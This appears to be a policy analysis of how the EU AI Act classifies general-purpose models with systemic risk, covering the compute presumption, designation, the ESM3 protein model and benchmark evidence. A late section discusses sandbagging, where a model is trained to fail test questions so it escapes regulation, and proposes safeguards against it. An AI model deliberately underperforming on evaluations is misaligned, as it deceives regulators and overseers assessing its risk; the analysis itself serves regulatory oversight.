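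Heim and Koessler read the Act as presuming that a model above the threshold has high-impact capabilities "and thus" poses systemic risk. Article 51(1) supports this reading because it classifies a model as having systemic risk if it meets any one of the listed conditions, and having high-impact capabilities is one of them.

Hacker and colleagues acknowledge that wording but argue that, under the Act as a whole, high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient for a model to be classified as having systemic risk. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk separately, and they read it as requiring a risk that is significant, specific to high-impact capabilities, and able to spread at scale through the companies that build on the model. If capability were enough, they argue, the class would include a leading model that could not cause systemic harm.

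The Commission's position lies between these two. Under its guidelines, a model enters the class because of its capabilities, and the provider can remove it by showing that it presents no systemic risk. For a provider that files its arguments on time, this differs little from the reading by Hacker and colleagues, because Article 52 requires the provider to demonstrate the absence of risk under either reading. The difference matters more for a provider that never filed. Suppose the Commission tries to fine such a provider for neglecting its risk assessment, and the provider replies that its model, though highly capable, never presented a systemic risk. If risk is a separate condition for belonging to the class, this reply is a defence, and the Commission may itself have to prove the risk, because Article 51(2) presumes only the capabilities. On the Commission's reading, the provider can no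 longer make this argument because it did not file it in time.

The text supports the Commission on procedure. Under Recital 112, which Mishcon de Reya reproduce, a model above the threshold is presumed to be a systemic-risk model, and the provider must show that it is not. But Hacker and colleagues are right that the risk a model poses must count at some point in the assessment. Otherwise, Article 52(2) would be useless to a provider whose model has high-impact capabilities.

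#### What a harmless leading model would look like

A provider could base a rebuttal on the word "specific" in the definition of systemic risk. Hacker and colleagues consider three meanings. On the narrowest, a risk is specific to advanced capabilities only if its whole category, such as help with cyberattacks, exists only in advanced models. That would exclude almost every risk, because older models present the same categories. On the broadest, a risk is specific if advanced models have the relevant capability, even if every other model has it too, which would include errors and discrimination by ordinary chatbots. Hacker and colleagues would prefer an open definition of this kind, but they conclude that the Act supports a middle reading, on which a risk is specific if it is significantly higher in the most advanced models than in less advanced ones.

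On the middle reading, a provider could test its model against older ones. If the model gave a would-be bioterrorist no more help than models from two years earlier, and the same were true of every other relevant risk, it would present no systemic risk as the Act defines it, even if the old and new models were all highly dangerous. Few leading models are likely to pass, because models with strong general abilities tend to have dangerous ones too. For example, a model that matches the leaders at programming will probably match them at finding software vulnerabilities.

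Limited distribution is a weaker argument, because the definition covers foreseeable harm to health, security or fundamental rights as well as reach, and reach can change quickly. A provider that offers its model to only twenty hospitals could open it to everyone the following week.

#### Why safeguards do not count

The European Commission does not accept the most natural argument for a leading developer, that its safeguards make the model safe. It considers that a model with mitigations still poses systemic risks, which the provider must continuously assess and mitigate. The provider can use its safeguards to comply with Article 55, but not to avoid it. When asked in its FAQ whether mitigations can keep a model out of the systemic-risk class, the Commission answers "Generally, no". The test is whether the model would present systemic risk without its safety and security measures.

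This makes practical sense because Article 55 requires providers to mitigate risk. If successful mitigation removed a model from the class, the provider would no longer have that duty and could drop the safeguards without breaching Article 55. The Commission could reopen its acceptance of the rebuttal, but only after learning that the safeguards were gone.

An example from Hacker and colleagues directly challenges this position. They treat risk as a separate requirement partly because a model with near-perfect guardrails might not present systemic risk. The Act does not exclude mitigations, and guardrails trained into a model could count as one of its "specific characteristics". Another possible objection is that the exclusion gives a careful developer no better chance of leaving the class than a careless one.

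The complaint is weaker than it looks, because a careful developer has less left to do under Article 55. Guardrails also stay near-perfect only if someone keeps testing them against new attacks, reports failures, and prevents thieves from copying the model and removing them. Article 55 imposes roughly these duties, so a provider exempted because of its guardrails would no longer be required to do the work that keeps them effective. The argument is stronger for open-source models, since users can remove the safeguards themselves, and Recital 112 warns that compliance measures may be harder to implement after release.

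The exclusion is less convincing for choices that shape the model's knowledge. Suppose a developer removes detailed virology from the training data, and the finished model cannot help to make a pathogen even with every filter switched off. If the Commission treated the data selection as a mitigation, it would be judging a hypothetical model trained on the unfiltered data. The guidelines invite providers to describe their data curation as evidence about capabilities. It would be more sensible to count such a choice in the provider's favour if the missing knowledge would be difficult to restore, and to disregard it if a little further training or a web search would be enough.

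### Two invented models

In the first hypothetical case, a provider uses 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train a language model over 60 days at a steady rate. A week before training starts, the provider notifies the Commission and files a forecast based on smaller versions of the model. It expects the model to score 55% on a broad set of tests on which the leading models score about 90%.

The compute evidence against this provider is weak. Its model is only 20% above the threshold and used about one thirty-eighth of the compute Epoch AI estimates for Grok-3. The Commission would want to know whether the provider used distillation, which could explain a strong model at this size. If it did not, and the finished model scores close to the forecast, the provider should succeed even under the "manifestly" test. The word "exceptionally" would be an obstacle only if the Commission gave it more weight than Article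 52(3) does.

Even a provider whose rebuttal succeeds would have the full duties until the Commission decides. The run passes 10^25 FLOP on day 50, which is 57 days after the notice. If the Commission takes 180 days from the notice to decide, the provider has the full duties for 123 days, so it must plan as if the rebuttal will fail.

Suppose a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP scores the same 55%. It is at fifty times the threshold and used slightly more compute than Grok-3. The benchmark results and the compute conflict, and the guidelines direct the Commission to consider how far the model exceeds the threshold. The provider will have to explain why so much compute produced so little capability. A fault may have corrupted the training data, in which case the training records should show the model falling behind its predicted progress. Or the developer may not yet have done the later training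 that teaches a model to use its abilities. That would be a poor argument, because the missing ability might take relatively little compute to add. An extra 5% would be 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is itself more than twice the threshold.

Timing makes this second contest harder. Nobody plans a run of that size expecting a mediocre model, so the notice would probably contain no arguments against classification. Useful evidence would appear only after the run had gone wrong, and the Commission would have to be willing to consider it late. The Commission would probably reject the provider's arguments if the explanation were poorly documented.

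The provider would have a better case if the model generated video. Such a model can count as general-purpose, and it might use enormous compute on images while being far behind the leading models at reasoning, programming and science. Its type of output is a specific characteristic in the ordinary sense of the words, and it would explain both the high compute and the weak scores.

### No known contest

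As of early December 2026, no provider is publicly known to have contested the presumption. This is weak evidence about how often providers have tried, because a contest involves confidential details of a model's design and training, and a provider has little reason to announce one.

Disagreements may also end before a formal decision. The European Commission describes technical compliance dialogues with providers as its first tool of choice in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, and notes that most relevant providers have signed the code of practice for general-purpose AI models. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, found the AI Office very cooperative before its enforcement powers began in August 2026. He reports that by the time the Office made its first formal requests for information, it expected providers to have checked for themselves whether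 their models met the criteria for systemic risk.

Commercial incentives probably also limit the number of contests. Companies with the most capable models can't plausibly deny their capabilities. Providers of weaker models would have to document for the regulator that their model is well behind the competition, perhaps in the month they launch it, and some may prefer to comply with Article 55.

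## How regulators reach models below the line

The provider of a model below 10^25 FLOP has no presumption to rebut, but the model can still be classified as having systemic risk. Under Article 51(1)(a) of the AI Act, a model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, regardless of how much compute went into it. The Commission can also designate a model under Articles 51(1)(b) and 52(4) if it decides that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a model with high-impact capabilities.

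### Matching the leaders with less compute

The European Commission's guidelines do not require a provider to notify the Commission of such a model, so the provider has to work out for itself whether the model matches the most advanced ones. The Commission can specify the benchmarks for this comparison in a delegated act, but it had not done so when it issued the guidelines.

Few models below the threshold are likely to qualify for designation. A developer that matched Grok-3 with 6 × 10^24 FLOP would have used about 1/77 of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok-3. The most likely candidates are models distilled from stronger ones, and perhaps models that match the leading models in a single dangerous field.

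If the Commission finds such a model, when the provider's duties start may depend on which power the Commission uses. Designation under Article 52(1) confirms duties that already exist, and the guidelines describe it as a response to a provider that breached its duty to notify. A provider below the line has no duty to notify, so on that reading the Commission would have to designate the model under Article 52(4), and the duties would start only when it informs the provider.

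Suppose a company releases a model with leading capabilities in January and the Commission designates it under Article 52(4) in October. The Commission could argue that the company had neglected its duties since January, because the capabilities alone triggered those duties. It would then have to prove the capabilities without a presumption. A fine for those nine months seems unlikely, because the Commission's own guidelines did not require the company to notify.

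### What the Commission weighs

When the Commission decides whether to designate a model, it must take into account the criteria in Annex XIII, which Prighter, Mätzler's firm, reproduces in *Annex XIII*. There are seven:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, measured in FLOP or indicated by estimated cost, time or energy use
- the types of input and output, including specific types such as biological sequences, and the state of the art for each type
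- benchmarks and evaluations of the model's capabilities, including its autonomy, its scalability, how readily it learns new tasks and which tools it can use
- whether the model has a high impact on the EU market because of its reach
- the number of registered end users

Under Recital 111, which Mishcon de Reya reproduce, the Commission should assess these criteria as a whole. The Act does not weight them or set a minimum score.

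The size criteria add little to the case for designating a model below the line. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so if the total is below 10^25, parameters × tokens is below about 1.7 × 10^24. Such a model can have very many parameters or a very large data set, but not both. Data quality is more informative, especially if a much stronger model wrote the data. The case for designation will usually depend on data quality, what the model can do, or how many people use it.

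#### A second presumption, about reach

Annex XIII contains a presumption of its own. If at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU have access to a model, the Commission must presume that the model has a high impact on the EU market because of its reach. (The Digital Markets Act also uses a figure of 10,000 business users, as part of its test for gatekeepers.)

The presumption based on business users has much weaker consequences than the one based on compute. It settles one of the criteria without placing the model in the class, and a provider that reaches 10,000 business users does not have to notify anyone. Article 52 has no separate procedure for rebutting this presumption, so the provider would presumably have to contest it while the Commission was considering designation.

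The count also suits some ways of distributing a model better than others. A company that sells access through its own servers registers its customers and can count them. If a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, a million people may use it without registering. A business customer that builds the model into an app with five million users would still count as one business user.

#### Equivalent to what?

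Article 51(1)(b) requires capabilities or an impact equivalent to those in Article 51(1)(a), which refers to the most advanced models. Recital 111 instead requires equivalence to capabilities or an impact "captured by the set threshold". The two standards were close when the leading models used about 10^25 FLOP, but the leading models now use far more. A model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP might now equal a typical model at 10^25 and still be well behind the leaders. Its capabilities would support designation under the recital but not under the Article. The Article should prevail, because a recital can help to interpret a provision but can't override it.

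Designation for impact alone is open to a different objection. A provider above the line can leave the class by showing that its model lacks high-impact capabilities. The provider of a chatbot with 40,000 business customers in the EU and middling test scores could use the same reasoning to argue that its model cannot present a systemic risk, however popular it is.

The Commission would probably say that it can designate a model below the threshold for its impact alone, since its earlier FAQ describes systemic risks as coming from the most advanced models "or from other models that have an equivalent impact". The Commission probably has the better argument, because otherwise the words "or an impact" in Article 51(1)(b) would have almost no effect. But it would then have trouble explaining why showing weak capabilities is enough for a provider above the threshold to avoid classification, but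 not for a provider below it.

### How much warning a provider gets

A provider can calculate a model's training compute before training it, but it can't know in advance how the Commission will weigh seven criteria in an overall assessment. It may know that its model is good at biology and has 8,000 business customers and still be unable to tell whether the Commission will designate the model. The guidelines provide no grace period after designation. The decision may come long after release, when it is too late to choose different training data.

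This is a serious objection to an open list of criteria, but safeguards reduce its force. Designation under Article 52(4) creates duties only for the future, so a provider that wrongly expected to escape designation doesn't become liable for the months before the decision. The Commission should also hear the provider before designating its model. The guidelines mention the right to be heard only for providers that contest the presumption, but Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights extends it to any individual measure that would affect a person adversely. A provider should therefore have some time to prepare between the draft decision and the final one.

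Leaving the list open also makes designation harder to avoid. If the Commission published exact cut-offs, a developer could stop just short of them, for instance by closing registration at 9,999 business users. The Commission could still make its decisions easier to predict, because Article 52(4) lets it specify and update the criteria by delegated act. Researchers have proposed numerical scores for capability and reach that it could use.

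The lack of warning is worse for a provider whose model actually has high-impact capabilities. Its duties begin without any decision by a regulator, and whether they apply depends on a comparison with competitors' models, which the provider may be unable to test thoroughly before releasing its own.

### Leaving the class after designation

Under Article 52(5) of the European Commission's text, a provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation six months after the decision. The request must contain objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since then. The Commission must take the request into account but does not have to carry out a reassessment. If it reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the provider must wait six months from that decision before asking again. For example, if the Commission designated a model on 1 March 2027, the provider could first ask on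 1 September. If the Commission upheld the designation on 1 December, the provider could ask again on 1 June 2028.

Because a provider must give new reasons when it requests reassessment, it can't use the request to argue that the Commission was wrong from the start. It has to make that argument in the EU courts, where the time limit for challenging a decision is normally two months. That deadline will have passed before the provider can ask for reassessment.

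The best new reason will often be that other models have improved. A model that was close to the leaders may be unremarkable a year later, and its provider can then ask the Commission to lift the designation. The request might also be stronger if the model has lost most of its business users.

| | Above 10^25 FLOP | Below it, with high-impact capabilities in fact | Below it, designated under Annex XIII |
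|---|---|---|---|
| Must the provider notify? | Yes, within two weeks | No, on the Commission's reading | No |
| Who must make the case? | The provider, against the presumption | The Commission | The Commission |
| When do the duties start? | When training compute passes the line | When the model has the capabilities | When the Commission informs the provider |
| Is there an express right to reassessment? | No | No | Yes, after six months and for new reasons |

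### Alerts from the scientific panel

The Commission can begin a designation on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the AI Act's scientific panel of 60 independent experts. Under Article 90 of the Act, the panel may send an alert if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions in Article 51. Article 52(4) mentions only alerts about a concrete risk, so an alert reporting merely that a small model had caught up with the leaders would not formally start a designation. The Commission could still act on that information on its own initiative.

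An alert must identify a contact point for the provider and give the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. According to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), at least a simple majority of the members must approve it, which means 31 votes if the panel is full. The AI Office then has two weeks to process a complete alert, according to Springlex's *Article 19 Handling of qualified alerts* (2025). The Office must either close the alert or launch measures such as requesting information or evaluating the model. These rules set no deadline for any later designation.

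The panel has limited means of its own to investigate a model. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that a third of the members can authorise a rapporteur to ask the Commission to request documents from a provider, but the AI Office may refuse. If nobody has notified the Commission of a model, the panel will probably have to start with published papers, public tests and its members' own knowledge.

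Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts to monitor models in the year before its enforcement powers began in August 2026. But the Commission did not appoint the panel until 1 June 2026, so there was no panel to send alerts for the first ten months of that period.

No qualified alert or designation had become public by early December 2026. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the scientific panel's members contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent loss-of-control incidents. The members met on 23 November and discussed how to define the panel's first work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear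 risks. The Commission's account of the meeting mentions no alert, but this is weak evidence that the panel has sent none, because alerts go to the AI Office through a secure interface. A designation should be easier to see, but only if the Commission publishes its list of systemic-risk models.

### The case of ESM3

ESM3 is a family of protein models from the company EvolutionaryScale. A user gives the model a partial description of a protein, such as a stretch of its amino-acid sequence, some of its three-dimensional structure or keywords for its function, and the model fills in the rest. Scientists can use it to design proteins that don't exist in nature. The smallest version has 1.4 billion parameters, and anyone can download it for research. The versions with 7 billion and 98 billion parameters are available only through the company's interface, which includes safety filtering.

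Taro Qureshi, Jacob Griffith and colleagues argue in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that the EU should subject ESM3 to the duties in Article 55. They divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier: design, learning from tests, building and weaponisation.

#### Does the model add to biological risk?

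Making several steps of an attack slightly easier can roughly double the chance that the whole attack succeeds. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of completing each of seven independent steps. The chance of completing all seven is 0.5^7, or about 0.8%. If a tool raises the chance to 60% on four of them, the chance of completing all seven rises to 0.5^3 × 0.6^4, or about 1.6%.

By the same arithmetic, the danger may still be small. If one of the remaining steps, such as getting dangerous material into a suitable laboratory, has a 0.1% chance of success, the tool raises the overall chance from about 1 in 64,000 to 1 in 31,000. Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge that their chain combines such obstacles into a single step. They based their ratings on ESM3's documentation and their own judgement, and did not test whether the model helps anyone.

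They also report the opposing view of Peppin and colleagues (2025), who think that current biological tools are highly capable but unlikely to increase real-world risk. Peppin and colleagues add that the risk is hard to assess because there are few robust models of it. Other researchers expect AI to help attackers considerably. The seven-step analysis gives the Commission a reason to examine ESM3, but it is too speculative to show that the model's impact equals that of the leading general-purpose models.

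#### Why the guidelines stand in the way

ESM3 looks like a plausible candidate for designation under the Annex XIII criteria. The annex names biological sequences as a type of input and output, and ESM3 is among the most advanced models for protein design. Recital 110 also lists lower barriers to weapons development among the systemic risks. But Article 51 applies only to general-purpose models, so the Commission would first have to find that ESM3 is one.

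The EU AI Act leaves open whether ESM3, a protein model, is general-purpose. Under Recital 98, a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data with self-supervision at scale, should count as general. Even the smallest ESM3 has 1.4 billion parameters. ESM3 can generate new protein sequences, predict structures, find sequences that fit a given structure and annotate functions. These could be the "wide range of distinct tasks" the Act requires, or several versions of one task.

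ESM3 is probably not a general-purpose model under the European Commission's guidelines. Their indicative criterion requires 10^23 FLOP of training compute and the ability to generate language, or images or video from text, and ESM3 generates none of these. The Commission chose 10^23 FLOP because it is typical for a model with a billion parameters and a large data set. It emphasises language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and it considers that no other type of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities. It counts computer code as text but doesn't mention proteins. One of its examples of a model that isn't general-purpose is a model of physical systems trained with 10^24 FLOP.

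Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the guidelines offer no clear route for classifying ESM3 as general-purpose, but the Commission could try to do so without amending them, by using an exception they already contain. Under the guidelines, a model that fails the criterion is still general-purpose if, "exceptionally", it displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. They also allow the opposite exception, so a model that writes text may fall outside the class if it can only transcribe speech. The Commission would have to explain why protein design involves a wide range of tasks when transcribing speech does not, and it might well fail.

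#### The compute figure

Qureshi and colleagues state that the smallest ESM3 took 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to train, ten times the compute in the indicative criterion. They give it 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion training tokens, and those numbers lead to a very different total:

6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (771 × 10^9) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP

The small model would have needed about 165 passes through the data set to use 1.07 × 10^24 operations, while the version with 98 billion parameters would have needed about 2.4. The published figure therefore almost certainly belongs to the largest version.

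The small model, which anyone can download, was probably trained with well below 10^23 FLOP. Reaching that figure would take more than 15 passes through the data. If so, the small model fails both the compute and language parts of the indicative criterion, while the large one fails only the language part.

#### Four ways to bring it in

Qureshi and colleagues propose four remedies:

1. The Commission could rely directly on the Act's definition to treat ESM3 as general-purpose, and then designate it.
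2. It could revise the guidelines, by removing the language requirement, adding an exemption from it, or counting a model as general if it performs many distinct tasks within one field.
3. The legislature could amend Article 51 so that the Commission can designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose.
4. The EU could use other laws, such as its export controls on dual-use goods or the proposed Biotech Act.

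They regard designation as the easiest short-term remedy and would also like the Commission to revise its guidelines. If the small model's compute is as low as estimated, it would not meet the indicative criterion even if the language requirement were removed. A test of generality within one field would work better without the 10^23 FLOP threshold, but it could impose the lower layer of duties on many scientific models that pose no unusual danger. Amending Article 51 would avoid this side effect by letting the Commission pick out a dangerous model without classifying the rest as general-purpose, but it would take the longest. Export controls could restrict transfers out of the EU but would do little about an attacker inside it.

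The usual safeguard for a dangerous biological model is to restrict who can use it. It is too late to do that for the small model, because none of these remedies would recover the copies people have already downloaded. Designating the 98-billion-parameter version could achieve more, because EvolutionaryScale still controls access to it.

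## What evidence can show about a model near the line

A provider that contests the presumption must show how capable its model is, and the European Commission must do the same when it designates a model below 10^25 FLOP for its capabilities. Compute can't settle either dispute. On 14 October 2025, the Commission's Joint Research Centre released six studies by outside experts on classifying general-purpose models. One is the compute study by Erben and colleagues, and two others propose ways to measure capability and reach. The studies aren't binding and don't represent the Commission's position, but they are detailed enough to test as evidence in these disputes.

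### One score from several benchmarks

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, rely on the fact that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. A single number can therefore capture much of what a whole set of tests measures. Their method has five steps:

1. Choose benchmarks that are widely accepted, public, cheap to run and still able to separate good models from better ones. The proposed set has exam questions (MMLU-Pro), hard science questions (GPQA-diamond), competition mathematics (MATH level 5) and short programming problems (HumanEval). It also has reduced versions of two tests of longer work, SWE-bench Verified for repairing software and MLE-bench for machine-learning engineering.
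2. Run many models of varying strength on all of them.
3. Standardise the results by subtracting each benchmark's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that a benchmark doesn't count for more just because its scores are widely spread.
4. Apply principal components analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the standardised scores that varies most from model to model. The method treats this first component as general capability.
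5. Pick a reference model that the regulator considers only just capable enough, and set the line at its score.

In a trial with 33 models and the first four benchmarks, the first component explained 69% of the variance and the second 18%. To score a model, Hobbhahn and colleagues write its results as fractions, multiply each by its benchmark's weight, add the four products and subtract 5.25. The weights are 3.27 for GPQA-diamond, 2.60 for MMLU-Pro, 2.30 for MATH level 5 and 1.98 for HumanEval.

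OpenAI's GPT-4o, the reference model in the trial, scored 0.99.

Suppose a regulator uses three benchmarks, and any two of them have a correlation of 0.7 across the models. By symmetry, the first principal component gives each standardised score the same weight, 1/√3 or about 0.577, and it explains (1 + 2 × 0.7)/3 = 80% of the variance.

| | Knowledge | Science | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all models | 60% | 50% | 40% |
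| Standard deviation | 10 points | 20 points | 20 points |
| Reference model | 75% | 70% | 60% |
| Contested model | 74% | 72% | 62% |

The reference model's scores are 1.5, 1.0 and 1.0 standard deviations above the mean, so the line is 0.577 × 3.5 = 2.02. The contested model's scores are 1.4, 1.1 and 1.1 standard deviations above the mean. Its combined score is 0.577 × 3.6 = 2.08, which puts it in the class. If it had scored 58% on coding, its combined score would be 1.96 and it would stay out of the class.

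If the coding test has 50 tasks, like the proposed subset of SWE-bench Verified, the difference between 62% and 58% is two tasks. The standard error of a score near 60% would be about 7 points, so the choice of tasks could easily decide the case.

### How far to trust a score near the line

The trial had equally close cases. Mistral Large scored 0.94, which differed from GPT-4o's score by the equivalent of about three of the 198 questions in GPQA-diamond. When Hobbhahn and colleagues added random errors of about 5 points to every result, about 4% of the pairs of models changed places, and the new ranking agreed closely with the old one (a Kendall's tau of 0.91, where 1 means identical). This supports the ranking as a whole, but models near the line are the most likely to change places with the reference model. A provider that relies on a margin as small as Mistral Large's has hardly called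 the presumption "manifestly" into question, and the Commission shouldn't designate a model on such a margin either.

The choice of reference model matters more than the noise. Nine of the 33 models are in the class if the line is set at GPT-4o, but only two are if it is set at o1-preview. Hobbhahn and colleagues chose GPT-4o for illustration and thought o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 more realistic by July 2025. They recommend reviewing the benchmarks and the line every six months. The regulator would still have to decide how many models count as "the most advanced", because the statistics can't determine that number.

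Some of the measurements also failed. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, came third from last because it kept running out of tokens before giving an answer. The smallest Llama 2 model has a recorded score of 73% on MATH level 5, against 48% for GPT-4o, which is almost certainly another error. Hobbhahn and colleagues call the trial a proof of concept and say that a real version would have to be much more rigorous.

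Still, the method can help with models well away from the line. The largest Llama 3.1 took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, nearly four times the EU threshold, but scored 0.52. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold. It scored 1.83. If GPT-4o had been the official reference, these results would have supported exempting Llama and designating DeepSeek-V3.

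### Counting a model's users

The Commission can also designate a model for its impact, which depends partly on how many people use it. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) defines reach as the number of people who interact with a model directly, for example by typing a question into a chatbot. This excludes people who only read an article the chatbot wrote, because counting them would put almost every internet user within reach of every major model.

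They propose three monthly counts for each model:

- registered users who send it more than N requests through a website or app
- internet addresses that send more than N requests without registering
- accounts that make more than N requests through an API, the connection that lets other software call the model

N should be more than one, to leave out people who try the model once. The API count has the same weakness as the Act's count of business users, because one account may represent everyone who uses an app. Röttger and colleagues therefore propose that every company that offers the model report its own users. The developer would report the app's operator as one account and the operator would report everyone who uses the app, so the double counting would make no practical difference.

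Public data such as download counts or web searches measure a model's popularity, but the regulator can't use them to determine how many people in the EU used it last month. Surveys don't work well either, because people who use a chatbot often don't know which model it runs on.

The candidate thresholds are rough because nobody has the data to set them precisely. Röttger and colleagues expect that a company would have to report once it serves some thousands of users, which would cover hundreds of companies. A model's reach would count towards systemic risk only when it has millions of users across all companies. The Act presumes high impact at 10,000 registered business users, so a model popular with firms could meet that threshold with far fewer users.

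User counts are in some ways better evidence than test scores, because most companies already keep them and they don't depend on how skilfully somebody prompts the model. But they support a narrower conclusion. Röttger and colleagues worry mainly about political, social and cultural biases that slightly shift the views of millions of people, and they accept that reach alone doesn't plausibly cause catastrophes. High counts could support designating a model for its impact, but low counts would do little to help a provider above the compute line contest the presumption, since reach can change quickly.

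The proposal also has practical gaps. It leaves out people who run a downloaded copy for themselves. It requires reports from companies that only host other developers' models, and Röttger and colleagues don't address whether the Act allows that. It would also count each version of a model separately, while the Commission's guidelines treat later versions as the same model, so the Commission would presumably have to combine the counts without counting anyone twice.

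### Benchmarks that no longer separate the leaders

Several of the proposed capability tests are now old. HumanEval dates from 2021. In the 2025 trial, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 97% on it and 95% on MATH level 5. Hobbhahn and colleagues themselves thought HumanEval might have stopped distinguishing the leading models by May 2025.

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 language benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29 of them, meaning that the top models' scores were too close to tell apart reliably. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, and so did those with fewer questions, which is a reason to expect more saturation in the 50-task subset. Keeping the questions private made no visible difference, though the sample had only four private benchmarks.

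Under the rule in the capability proposal, a benchmark is saturated once the top three models are within 1 percentage point of its ceiling. That is probably too late. Akhtar and colleagues instead compare the gap between the best and the fifth-best model with the noise:

R = (best score − fifth score) / standard error of the difference

saturation index = exp(−R²)

Suppose a benchmark has 400 questions, and the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 90%. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating the results, the index counts the 400 questions as √400 = 20. The standard error is then about 9 points, R is 0.22 and the index is 0.95, which counts as very high saturation. The 1-point rule would keep this benchmark in use. Without the square root, all 400 questions would count and the index would fall to 0.38, which is only moderate.

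Benchmark saturation is a bigger problem for the Commission than for the provider. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a saturated benchmark may still work as a coarse filter. If every leading model scores about 95%, a genuine score of 60% is good evidence that a model is well behind. But a score of 94% is little evidence of whether a model matches the leaders, so the Commission would need harder tests to justify a designation.

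A regulator can also avoid tying the line to one fixed set of tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, place models and benchmarks on a common scale with the formula

expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where σ is an S-shaped curve between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 results from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Two models don't need to have taken the same tests, as long as other models link the tests together, so a regulator can retire an old benchmark and keep the scale.

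On this scale, GPT-4o scores 1.77 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, while the leading models improved by about 0.55 a year. A line at GPT-4o would therefore have been about 1.6 years behind GPT-5. Measuring the distance in years would give the Commission a fairly intuitive way to decide how far behind is far enough. The ordering of models doesn't seem to depend much on the choice of tests, since *Messier* (2026) reports a similar ordering from a different mix of benchmarks.

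Any single score hides specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on software repair and worse on a test that uses images. A protein model such as ESM3 would score very poorly on text-based tests. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, warns that a model with middling general scores may still help with a cyberattack, and recommends adding human red-teaming and tests for specific dangers. Such evidence matters most when a provider argues that its model is harmless, because general scores don't measure harm.

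### When a low score pays

Developers normally want high scores, but a provider seeking an exemption gains from low ones. It could train the model to fail particular questions, which researchers call sandbagging. It could also test an unaltered model badly, with poor prompts, missing tools or too tight a limit on its reasoning. Deliberately bad testing is hard to tell from carelessness. For example, DeepSeek-R1 placed near the bottom of the 2025 trial without anybody intending it.

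One of the proposal's cost-saving measures increases the incentive to score low. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that a model scoring below 65% on MMLU-Pro needn't take the other tests. In their trial, Gemini 1.5 Flash was in the class with an overall score of 1.34, but it scored 68% on MMLU-Pro, so a drop of less than four points on that test would have removed it from the class. The 65% cutoff is only illustrative, but any early exit would let a provider keep a model out of the class by having it do badly on a single test.

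They describe several safeguards against deliberate underperformance. A weak result damages a developer's reputation with customers. This deters less if the developer advertises one set of results and files another, so the Commission should compare the two. Fixed instructions for running each test leave less room for bad testing, at least on question-and-answer benchmarks. They also propose forbidding training on the test questions and letting the regulator keep some questions hidden. Hidden questions should help against underperformance even if they don't prevent saturation, because a model that has learned to fail the public questions will probably do better on new ones.

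Their last answer is that the regulator's result should prevail if the regulator gets substantially better performance with the methods the provider said it used. This is too generous to a provider that openly reports a weak method, since repeating the method will give the same weak result. A better rule would let the regulator's result prevail whenever it came from methods available to ordinary customers. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), Epoch AI's capabilities index already does something similar by taking each model's best score across settings. Under that rule, a provider gains nothing from a bad test if anyone else has run a good one, although the regulator would have to discard results inflated by leaked questions.

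None of this can prove that a model lacks an ability. As Erben and colleagues note, a model may fail a task because the tester didn't draw the ability out. They propose checking for models that perform unusually well for their declared compute, which could mean that the provider under-reported it. The same comparison would also identify models with suspiciously low scores for their compute.

### Distilled models and longer reasoning

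Comparisons between scores and compute are becoming less reliable, because developers have found other ways to improve models. In one example from the study by Erben and colleagues, models used to need about 34 billion parameters to solve 80% of a set of school mathematics problems. Further training on good synthetic data raised the score of a model with 1.3 billion parameters from 45% to 68%, using about 2% of its original training compute. Small models still seem to reason less flexibly across subjects, so one benchmark score can exaggerate such gains, and a varied set of tests is safer.

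Distillation raises the same difficulty. Erben and colleagues see no reliable way to work out how much a distilled model, the student, has benefited from the compute used to train the stronger model, its teacher. One widely used data set drew on 17 models, many of them with undisclosed compute. Erben and colleagues would count the compute a teacher uses to produce signals tailored to the student, but not the compute used to train the teacher. A regulator that suspects distillation will learn more by testing the student. If the student matches the leading models, its low compute is no reason to leave it outside the class.

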